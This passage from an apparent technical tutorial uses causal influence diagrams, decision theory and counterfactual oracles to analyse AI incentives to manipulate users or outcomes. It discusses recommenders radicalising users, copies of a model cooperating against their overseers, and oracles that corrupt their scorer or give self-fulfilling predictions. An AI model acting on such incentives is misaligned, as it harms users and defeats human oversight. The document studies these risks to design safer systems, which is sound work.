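In the two-post example, suppose the user's opinions are the delicate state and calm posts are the default. An uninfluenced user clicks on heated posts at a rate of 0.45, so two heated posts score 0.90, compared with 1.00 for two calm ones. The system therefore chooses calm posts, regardless of how heated posts would affect the user's opinions.

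Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to carry out the second step. The most principled is to simulate the trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or hold that state at its present value. They classify Everitt and colleagues' repaired recommender as an example of the last method because it freezes a model of the user's preferences.

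If the estimate depends on anything the agent's action affects, the incentive returns. The whole-session click model has this problem because it scores heated posts using the opinions that heated posts produce. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot generally determine these path-specific effects, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

An agent with this objective does not try to keep the delicate state constant. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person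 falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

### Side effects that remain

An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a hammer.

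Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. A population of neural networks made the recommendations. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst, which favoured networks whose users had become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this selection, treating users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as an ordinary part of the environment.

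All three versions of the method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some change, because users grew to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, since they showed users the same topics more often. The simulated preferences were therefore not stable, and the method could not make the system safe.

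The same could happen in a real recommender. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who, given their present views, is most interested in content that would radicalise them. A system with no incentive to change this user's views would still show them that content.

### Choosing what counts as delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A reward may be hard to specify because there is no defensible ranking of the outcomes, as with political opinions, or because the designers can't describe the ranking they want. Enforcement or the law can also cause difficulty. An agent might alter the program that punishes it, and rewarding it for moving an asset's price might amount to market manipulation. Designers may also want to leave a variable alone because another agent uses it, for example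 to measure the first agent's performance.

This choice can determine whether the system shows heated posts. In the two-post example, suppose the second heated post gets 0.80 clicks because the first one made users more attached to the service. If the designer regards attachment as loyalty and treats it as an ordinary part of the environment, heated posts score 1.25 again and the system shows them. If the designer classifies attachment as delicate, they score 0.90 and the system doesn't show them.

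In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that it was wrong to try to influence preferences but acceptable to build loyalty through good service. They describe this choice as a complicated ethical decision. The line would be harder to draw for a chatbot that offers companionship, where users' attachment may be critics' main worry. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that it may be unclear how to divide a real system into variables, and that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe.

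### Mechanisms that change within one interaction

All of this assumes that the modeller can separate a mechanism from the events it governs. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by imagining that the same interaction repeats many times and the agent adapts only between repetitions. In the forum discussion of their paper, Roman Leventov objected that this assumption is dangerous for agents that can reflect and plan. A person can change how they make a certain kind of decision after a single event. Other agents who know this can account for it, so the diagram would need arrows from ordinary events to mechanisms within one interaction.

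Leventov also argued that the recommender diagram already mixes the two levels, because it shows the model of the user's opinions as an ordinary variable when he considers it a mechanism.

The modeller can meet the first objection by describing the person with a more complicated rule that never changes. The rule can say that a user's response to each post depends on all the earlier posts, rather than that the user switches rules after a heated post. This needs an arrow from every earlier post to every later response. The extra arrows create extra paths, so the graph rules out fewer incentives.

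Ånestrand instead gives each time step its own mechanisms. A mechanism can depend on the previous one and on what has just happened, through "update edges". If each step is a single post or chat message, the diagram can show a mechanism changing partway through a session. Ånestrand then derives a simpler model of the system after learning has settled. That model would not describe a user who is still changing.

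Users may also change their behaviour because they know a recommender is influencing them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who cut back on recommended content, either steadily or in response to events. They prove that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. A modeller should draw these users as agents with decision rules. In the two-post example, if users noticed the effect of heated posts and skipped half of those that came second, the 0.80 would fall to 0.40, and the session-trained system would return to calm posts after its next retraining.

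## Modelling agents that are predicted or copied: diagrams and world programs

In an ordinary CID, an agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decision. This works for a recommender whose users react to posts after seeing them, but less well for an agent whose choice someone has already predicted, or whose copy makes the same choice elsewhere. In the diagram, an earlier prediction stays the same whichever policy the modeller tries out.

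A modeller who draws the diagram this way assumes causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Under other decision theories, the prediction an agent expects can vary with its choice. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that earlier incentive analysis assumed agents that follow CDT, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. They expect AI systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect a system's code and weights.

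### Three ways to value a choice

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

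Nozick saw two seemingly valid arguments here, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts. Agents who take one box usually find a million in it, which favours taking one. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always adds 1,000. The arguments correspond to different calculations on different graphs:

```
(1) Condition on the act
    choice → prediction        (correlation only)
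    choice → payoff ← prediction

(2) Intervene on the act
    predisposition → choice → payoff
    predisposition → prediction → payoff
    do(choice) cuts the arrow predisposition → choice

(3) Intervene on the decision rule
    decision rule → choice → payoff
    decision rule → prediction rule → prediction → payoff
    do(decision rule) cuts neither path
```

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first calculation, which gives the payoff the agent would expect if it learned that it had made a given choice. This payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one box and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for two boxes, so EDT recommends one box.

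CDT uses the second. The intervention separates the choice from the predisposition that the predictor detected, so the probability *p* that the opaque box is full is the same for either choice. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever the predictor did.

An ordinary CID gives CDT's answer even if the modeller adds a node for the agent's predisposition. An arrow from that node to the choice would be an information link, so the modeller would evaluate policies that override the predisposition, and the prediction would stay the same under all of them.

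Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the third calculation. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In graph (3), the decision rule affects the choice, and it also affects the prediction through the predictor's model of the agent. A one-boxing rule is worth 990,000 and a two-boxing rule is worth 11,000.

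EDT and FDT agree here, but they disagree when a correlation has no such mechanism behind it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the system finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the system a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true: there is a scandal, or the system would pay on receiving the message.

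Once the message has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays 100 million to avoid the news that it has lost 150 million, even though paying has no effect on the scandal. An agent that pays whenever the message arrives loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million, while one that refuses loses an average of 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. A modeller who always conditions on the act would wrongly conclude that the system gains by influencing the scandal.

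### When the agent appears to gain by influencing the prediction

An ordinary CID of Newcomb's problem has no path from the choice to the prediction, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on the prediction. Graph (3) admits one if the modeller treats the decision rule as the decision.

The incentive is large. An agent with a one-boxing rule expects 990,000. If only the prediction changed to what it would have been under a two-boxing rule, the opaque box would be full just 1% of the time and the agent would expect 10,000. Graph (1) also contains a path through the prediction, but the first arrow on that path is not causal, so the test does not apply.

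Timing also matters. If developers choose an agent's decision rule before the predictor examines the agent, the rule causes the prediction in the ordinary sense, and even CDT recommends a one-boxing rule. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, but would have no reason to accept one afterwards.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself would adopt a rule that does well against anyone who examines it from then on. It would not protect itself against someone who got its original code before the rewrite, because it regards that person's predictions as out of its control. A modeller therefore needs to know when the predictor got its information, as well as when the agent can still change.

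Letting the agent observe the prediction introduces another modelling choice. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million in the second box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the 1,000 in the first. An agent that sees the million gets 1,000 more by taking both boxes, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking both. The predictor foresees this, so these agents usually find the second box empty and average 11,000.

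An updateless decision theory evaluates whole decision rules and does not condition on what the agent has seen. The rule "take only the million if it is there, and take the 1,000 if it is not" has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both features are necessary, since an agent that picks a rule after conditioning on the full box would still take both boxes.

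In these cases, information can also have negative value. In an ordinary CID, an extra observation never lowers the best attainable utility, because the agent can choose a policy that ignores it. But seeing into the second box lowers an EDT agent's expected payoff from 990,000 to 11,000, so, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the agent would pay for a blindfold.

What the predictor predicts also matters. If it predicts the agent's final choice, it will always be wrong about an agent that takes both boxes when it sees that the second is full and only the second when it sees that it is empty. The graph would contain a cycle, because the choice and the prediction would depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which specifies its response to each possible observation.

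### Two copies of one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the twin cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so a CDT agent defects. But two identical deterministic programs must make the same choice, so they get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

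Moving from the act to the decision rule does not settle this case, because the modeller still has to decide whether one copy's rule affects the other's. MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "intervening on the agent's policy":

```
Change one physical compilation
    source code → agent's policy → agent's action → payoff
    source code → twin's policy → twin's action → payoff

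Change how the shared source code compiles
    agent's policy → agent's action → payoff
    agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's action → payoff
```

In the first graph, an intervention changes the compiled program on one machine but not on the other. This is physical causation, the kind that Judea Pearl's causal graphs normally represent. In the second, the intervention changes what the code does wherever it runs, so the twin's policy changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call this second graph a logical-causal model.

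An engineer could be in either position. One who can patch a single copy after the copying should make it defect, because it will get 3 if the other still cooperates. One writing the code that both copies will run should make them cooperate. Only the second graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the twin's action. With a cooperative policy the agent gets 2, but it would get 0 if the twin alone did what it would have done under a policy of defection.

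The twin need not be an exact copy. If it matches the agent's action 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With the link and these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the twin matches more than 75% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by how they calculate expected utility and whether they are updateless. In this table, "FDT" is the updateless version:

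| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's decision rule physically influences the predictor. It defects against a twin because neither copy's rule physically influences the other's.

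The choice of graph could matter for safety. MacDermott and colleagues observe that some alignment proposals use several AI agents to police one another, in the hope that they will not cooperate against their overseers. An analyst who drew copies of one model as physically separate agents would find no incentive to cooperate that arises from their shared code.

It is much less clear how anyone could discover the arrows of the second graph. A researcher can estimate physical effects by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment, but no one has an equivalent procedure for logical effects. MacDermott and colleagues concede that they cannot say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for analysing machine learning systems, since it needs only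 data on how decision rules correlate with outcomes.

### World programs

A world program describes a decision problem in code instead of a graph. The idea comes from Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai considers a decision algorithm *S* that knows its own source code, receives its memories and sensory data as an input *X*, and has to return an output. Dai then asks what would follow if *S* returned *Y* instead of *Z*.

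Any program that calls *S* with input *X* will receive *Y*, and *S* can trace what that program does next. The choice of *Y* also has consequences for a program that never calls *S* but calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output. Dai treats the physical universe as a large program of this kind, in which *S* may occur in many places. For each possible output, *S* estimates how the programs it cares about would run, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

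The theory is updateless, as one of Dai's examples shows. An agent has 100 dollars, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent must decide whether to give the money away. On tails, it receives 10,000 dollars if a predictor expects that it would have given the money away on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would give ends up with an average of 5,050 dollars (0 on heads and 10,100 on tails), while one that would refuse always keeps its 100. Dai's agent gives up the money even after seeing heads, because it still cares about the run of the program in which the coin landed tails. The theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

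Here are two world programs for Newcomb's problem. In both, `agent()` returns 1 for one box and 2 for two boxes. The first closely follows a program in Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), and for simplicity its predictor is perfect.

```
def world_with_call():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque + (1_000 if choice == 2 else 0)

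def world_with_constant():
    prediction = 1
    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque + (1_000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

Substituting different agents gives these payoffs:

| Program | Agent returns 1 | Agent returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor calls the agent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The predictor holds a constant | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

An agent that always returns 1 wins a million in both worlds, so no record of its choices and winnings could show which program describes its situation. But two-boxing would have lost the agent 999,000 in the first program and gained it 1,000 in the second.

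Someone who claims that the agent benefits from being predictable is assuming the first program. Which program is right may depend on when it starts. If the predictor ran the agent's code yesterday and wrote down the answer, a program that starts before that run gets the prediction by calling the agent's code, while one that starts today contains only the written answer.

### Marking where the agent occurs

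After writing the program, the modeller still has to say which parts of it are the agent, and this determines what changes together when the agent "chooses differently". In `world_with_call`, someone could mark both calls or only the second. If both change their output from 1 to 2, the payoff falls to 1,000. If only the second changes, the payoff rises to 1,001,000, as it does with the stored constant.

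Soares defends marking both in *notes on can you control the past*. He thinks his decision procedure controls what happens after each place where it runs, though he does not think he personally controls the past. The predictor examined one instance of the algorithm, and the person choosing now is another. The opaque box is full because that algorithm takes one box.

Searching a world program for calls to the agent by name can miss some of the agent's occurrences. In Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), the predictor calls `agent2()`, a program whose code may look nothing like the agent's but always returns the same output. A modeller who marked only `agent()` would conclude that the agent controls its choice but not the prediction. Nesov also considers a version that receives the agent's action as a parameter, `world3(action)`. The parameter draws attention to one route by which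 the agent affects the payoff and away from the other. Nesov calls the resulting error "explicit dependence bias", and a CID with only one decision node can lead to the same mistake.

Nesov recommends leaving the dependence out of the problem statement and inferring it from the definitions of the agent and the world. This requires a way to recognise the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a reasoner would still recognise it if it were written in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. They also ask how to represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or one that works from an imperfect model of the agent. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) wrote that it was still an unsolved problem to decide when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

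Causal diagrams have the same difficulty. CDT needs one node for the agent's action, but Soares and Fallenstein object that a sufficiently accurate description of the world would contain no such basic object, only transistors whose behaviour gives rise to the action. It may be hard to draw a boundary around "the action" of a system that spreads itself over several machines. Even a clear boundary can leave out something relevant. If some actions require more computation than others and could overheat the machine, a model that reduces each action to a single node may omit the information needed to compare them.

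They accept that a single node may be good enough in practice. They also say that a graph for UDT is much harder to construct than one for CDT, because it has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer UDT's graphs.

### What a fixed program would have done otherwise

If `agent()` always returns 1, the statement "`agent()` returns 2" is mathematically false. Asking what would have happened if it had returned 2 is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if `agent()` returns 2, the world pays five million" counts as true.

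Slepnev found a way for an agent to reason about its own options despite this. The agent searches for proofs, up to a length limit, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns *A*, `world()` returns *U*". It then returns the *A* paired with the largest *U* found. For `world_with_call`, it can easily prove that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to 1,000, so it returns 1.

The agent could be misled if it proved early on that it would not return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 leads to five million, which would make it return 2 and contradict the first proof. This cannot happen if its rules of proof are consistent. The agent never discovers which of its options are impossible and can therefore compare them.

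This does not help someone analysing another program. Slepnev warns that an agent reasoning about a different agent in this way would "fail miserably". Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". An outside proof search can show that the program never outputs "Med". It can therefore prove that outputting "Med" would yield 3, and may recommend "Med" as the best option. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. A modeller who can run a trained system with fixed weights is in the same position as the outside proof search, because the modeller can find out what the system does and so rule out everything else.

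Using probabilities does not remove the problem, because the probability of a payoff given an event that cannot happen is undefined. A comment on Slepnev's post shows that checking an agent's beliefs against the facts is not enough either. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 otherwise. If it believes that returning 1 would yield only 1 and returning 2 would yield 5, it will return 2 and receive 5. Both beliefs are then true as logical conditionals, the first only because the agent never returns 1.

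Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They think the problem is technical, because mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. Until the problem is solved, they require the modeller to supply a graph of the logical dependencies. An FDT diagram can therefore show what follows from an assumed link between an agent and its predictor, but it is not independent evidence that the link exists.

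In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which might well have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They replied that the predictor models the function the agent actually runs, so the agent would still have to imagine that function's predicted output changing. Their reply is weaker where the predictor examines the agent's general disposition, because a different disposition would have led to a different prediction by ordinary causation.

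In the 2026 discussion, Dai wrote that it was still unclear what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals, and he has not claimed to have solved the problem.

### How the predictor works

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Schwarz argues that when the boxes are transparent, an agent who takes both is guaranteed 1,000 more than it would get by taking one. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and a rational agent who finds an empty box was unlucky to face this test.

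Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair. A predictor could reward only agents that decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no reason to adopt the rule. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards a predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, so any agent can get the reward by predictably taking one box.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT in cases where agents know in advance how their choices will turn out. Gallow argues that some of the supposed problems are not problems, and that others belong to theories of what would be true under a supposition, which CDT uses but does not have to supply. The two world programs fit this defence well, since they differ on what would have happened and not on how to choose once that is known.

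In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. A real predictor could use statistical patterns, such as links between people's histories and their choices. For EDT to favour one box with these payoffs, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that people should take both boxes when the predictor relies on such a pattern, because their choice does not affect the pattern.

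Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of a human would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether they are the simulated person or the real one. The simulated person's choice causes the box to be full or empty, so CDT can recommend taking only one box. If the participant gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about what the real person wins, one-boxing gains 1,000,000 if they are the simulation and loses 1,000 if they are real, so it is better by 500,000 − 500 = 499,500 on average. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

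"99% reliable" can describe a predictor's accuracy overall or its accuracy for each choice. Neal discusses Isaac Levi's argument that the first doesn't guarantee the second. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts "two boxes" is right 99% of the time. Everyone who takes one box then gets nothing, so even EDT recommends taking both. Neal follows most writers in requiring the same accuracy for each choice, and the calculations above also assume this.

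Neal's two cases correspond roughly to the two world programs. A statistical predictor resembles the program with the stored constant, because it works from facts that the present choice doesn't change, while a simulator resembles the program that calls the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish a predictor that models the agent's reasoning from a mere statistical correlation, but they don't require the model to be conscious or to leave the agent unsure whether it is inside a simulation.

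Software allows a case between these two. Anyone who reads the one-line program "return 1" can predict its output perfectly without running it, so there is no simulated agent that might wonder whether it is real. CDT would treat the reader's prediction as fixed by the time the program runs, while FDT would treat it as depending on the program's output. Knowing how the reader makes the prediction does not settle this disagreement, so the modeller still has to choose whether the prediction counts as an occurrence of the agent.

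## Adding numbers and testing the structure

A graph shows which incentives are possible, but the functions and probabilities attached to it determine whether an incentive is present and how strong it is. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. A modeller can also use numbers to test the graph. If they are unsure about leaving out an arrow, they can put it back and calculate how strong its effect would have to be to change what the agent does.

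### Why a permitted dependence is almost always present

As mentioned earlier, an open path makes two variables dependent under almost every choice of probabilities. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proves this for variables with finitely many values. The argument has five steps:

1. List the free numbers in the model, which are the entries in its probability tables. Each way of filling in the tables is a point in a space with one dimension per number.
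2. Two variables are independent, given some others, only if these numbers satisfy certain polynomial equations.
3. If the graph does not imply the independence, at least one way of filling in the tables violates the equations, so they are not true automatically.
4. The solutions to such equations have zero volume, just as a line has zero area.
5. A graph permits only finitely many dependences, and finitely many sets of zero volume still have zero volume when combined.

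For example, suppose a firm's chance of survival is *a* if investors read a prediction that it will fail and *b* if they don't. The possible pairs (*a*, *b*) form a square, and the prediction makes no difference only on the diagonal, where *a* = *b*. A point picked at random from the square has probability 0 of lying on that diagonal. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends results of this kind to models that no finite list of numbers can describe.

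Everitt and colleagues expect the result to extend to incentives, which is plausible for instrumental control incentives. With the policy fixed, expected utility is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, so if two expected utilities can differ, they usually will.

Value of information is different because it depends on which decision is best, and inequalities determine that. If a modeller picked the fitness tracker's accuracy under each firmware version at random between 0 and 1, both accuracies would fall on the same side of one half in half the models, so knowing the version would have no value in those models.

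A weak incentive often leaves behaviour unchanged. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, in the decision problems it studies, almost all choices of probabilities and utilities give a single optimal decision. When that decision is strictly better than a finite number of alternatives, a sufficiently weak extra influence cannot change which is best.

### How weak a dependence can be

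Meek's theorem rules out only exact independence. Meek says the interesting problems in learning a graph from data involve distributions that nearly satisfy an independence the graph does not imply.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often dependences that a graph permits are close to zero. They generated random graphs in which each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% of the models had at least one permitted dependence with a correlation below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001.

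Strong arrows can also leave two variables nearly independent if their effects cancel. Suppose *X*₁ affects *X*₃ directly with weight *a*₁₃, and also through *X*₂ with weights *a*₁₂ and *a*₂₃. The covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₃ is then *a*₁₃ + *a*₁₂*a*₂₃, which is close to zero when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and similar sizes. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small weights, near-independence became less common in sparse graphs but not in dense ones, which have more paths that can cancel.

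*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) reports a similar result for models with nonlinear relationships. In sparse graphs with six variables, every dependence the graph permits was above 0.03 in only about half of the distributions, and above 0.1 in a fifth of them.

Given these figures, a modeller can't assume that the effect along an open path is large enough to matter. But the figures include every model with at least one weak dependence, so a typical dependence may not be negligible.

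### Cutting the path from an answer to the world

We can trace one incentive from the graph to the numbers using Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, the question-answering system described earlier. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so the path answer → world state → reward is always missing at least one arrow.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call an occasion on which nobody sees the answer an erasure. Let *I* be 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, let *F* be the quantity in question, and let *o* be the system's answer. The reward is

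*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best answer is the expected value of *F*. Since only erasures earn a reward, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. And since nobody reads the answer during an erasure,

E[*F* | erasure, *o*] = E[*F* | erasure] for every *o*.

The missing arrow from answer to world state means that the system can't change its target by choosing a different answer. During an erasure, the world state still has value of control, but the system can't influence it.

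Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the published prediction was 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its predictions.

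There are other ways to cut the path. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle as a twin network, with one copy of the world in which people read the answer and another in which nobody does. Only the second copy affects the reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so the design relies on that model rather than on hiding real answers.

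### Letting a rewarded answer leak

Suppose a counterfactual oracle must predict whether a firm will survive the year. The firm survives with probability 0.80 unless investors read the answer "it will fail", in which case it fails with probability 0.95. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. During an erasure the answer should stay hidden, but it leaks to investors with probability *e*.

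During an erasure, the chances of being right are:

- "survive": 0.80
- "fail": 0.20(1 − *e*) + 0.95*e* = 0.20 + 0.75*e*

Predicting failure is better when

0.20 + 0.75*e* > 0.80, so *e* > 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

The frequency of erasures does not affect this threshold because it multiplies the expected reward for both answers.

However, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the firm's fate for every *e* above 0. This incentive exists if expected utility would change were the firm's fate alone set to what it would have been under the other answer. If the system says "survive" but the firm's fate follows the answer "fail", the system's chance of being right drops from 0.80 to 0.80 − 0.75*e*.

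| Leak probability *e* | "Survive" is right | "Fail" is right | Best answer | Loss of accuracy if the firm's fate followed the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | survive | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.275 | survive | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.575 | survive | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | either | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.875 | fail | 0.675 |

In the second and third rows the incentive is present, but the system gives the same answer as it would without a leak. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. Below the threshold, a prediction of failure could change whether the firm fails, but the system has no reason to make that prediction.

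The threshold is much lower for a firm with less certain prospects. If the chance of survival is 0.55, "fail" is right with probability 0.45(1 − *e*) + 0.95*e* = 0.45 + 0.50*e*. This exceeds 0.55 when *e* > 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. For a firm that is more likely than not to survive, with survival probability *s* and a probability *f* of failing after investors read "fail", the threshold is

*e* = (2*s* − 1)/(*s* + *f* − 1).

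If *f* is no greater than *s*, the threshold is at least 1, so no leak can make "fail" the better answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if letting people read the answers does not change which answer is best. Such questions are safer to ask even without erasures.

How much the system gains is a poor guide to how much harm it causes. When the chance of survival is 0.80 and *e* is 0.81, switching its answer to "fail" raises its chance of being right by only 0.0075. But the system has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will occur, so people also read "fail" when no erasure occurs. In those cases, the firm's chance of failing rises from 20% to 95%.

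### Answers that can shift gradually

The threshold exists because the system can give only two answers. With the profit predictions in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, any leak would change the best answer. Suppose a company would make *m* if nobody read the prediction, and the system minimises its expected squared error while taking its own influence into account. With a leak probability of *e*, it minimises

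(1 − *e*)(*m* − *o*)² + *e*(0.7*m* + 0.6*o* − *o*)².

Setting the derivative with respect to *o* to zero gives

*o* = *m*(1 − 0.72*e*)/(1 − 0.84*e*).

For a company that would make 6, the best prediction is 6 with no leak, about 6.08 with a 10% chance of a leak, 6.62 with a 50% chance and 10.5 if the answer always leaks. Because any change in the chance of a leak changes the best prediction, a modeller working with numerical answers has to decide how large a distortion is acceptable.

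### Testing every missing arrow

The leak calculation turns a yes-or-no question about structure into a question about a number. The original diagram of an erasure is the special case in which *e* is 0. A modeller can treat other missing arrows in the same way:

1. List the arrows whose absence the conclusion depends on.
2. Put each one back with an adjustable strength.
3. Find the strength at which the optimal policy changes, or at which the change becomes unacceptable.
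4. Ask whether the real system could plausibly reach that strength.

The table applies this to the firm with an 80% chance of survival.

| Missing arrow | How it might exist | Strength at which the best answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| answer → firm's fate, during an erasure | Staff read hidden answers and tell investors | 80% of hidden answers leak |
| firm's fate → reward, when people read the answer | The scoring program sometimes runs when it should not | 44% of published answers receive a score, if 10% of occasions are erasures |
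| answer → scoring program | An answer corrupts the program that scores it | 80% of attempts to corrupt it succeed |

The second threshold depends on how often erasures occur. Suppose a fraction *q* of occasions are erasures, and the program mistakenly scores a fraction *r* of the published answers. On a published answer that receives a score, "fail" has an expected reward of 0.90 and "survive" 0.60. On a hidden answer, the rewards are −0.60 and 0.60. Predicting failure is therefore better when

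0.30(1 − *q*)*r* > 1.20*q*, so *r* > 4*q*/(1 − *q*).

The threshold for mistakes in when the reward is given is 44% with erasures on 10% of occasions, but only 4% with erasures on 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that erasures should be rare, which lets people read most of the answers but also makes the design more sensitive to these mistakes. An analyst who tested only the leak of hidden answers would miss this, because the frequency of erasures doesn't affect the threshold for leaks.

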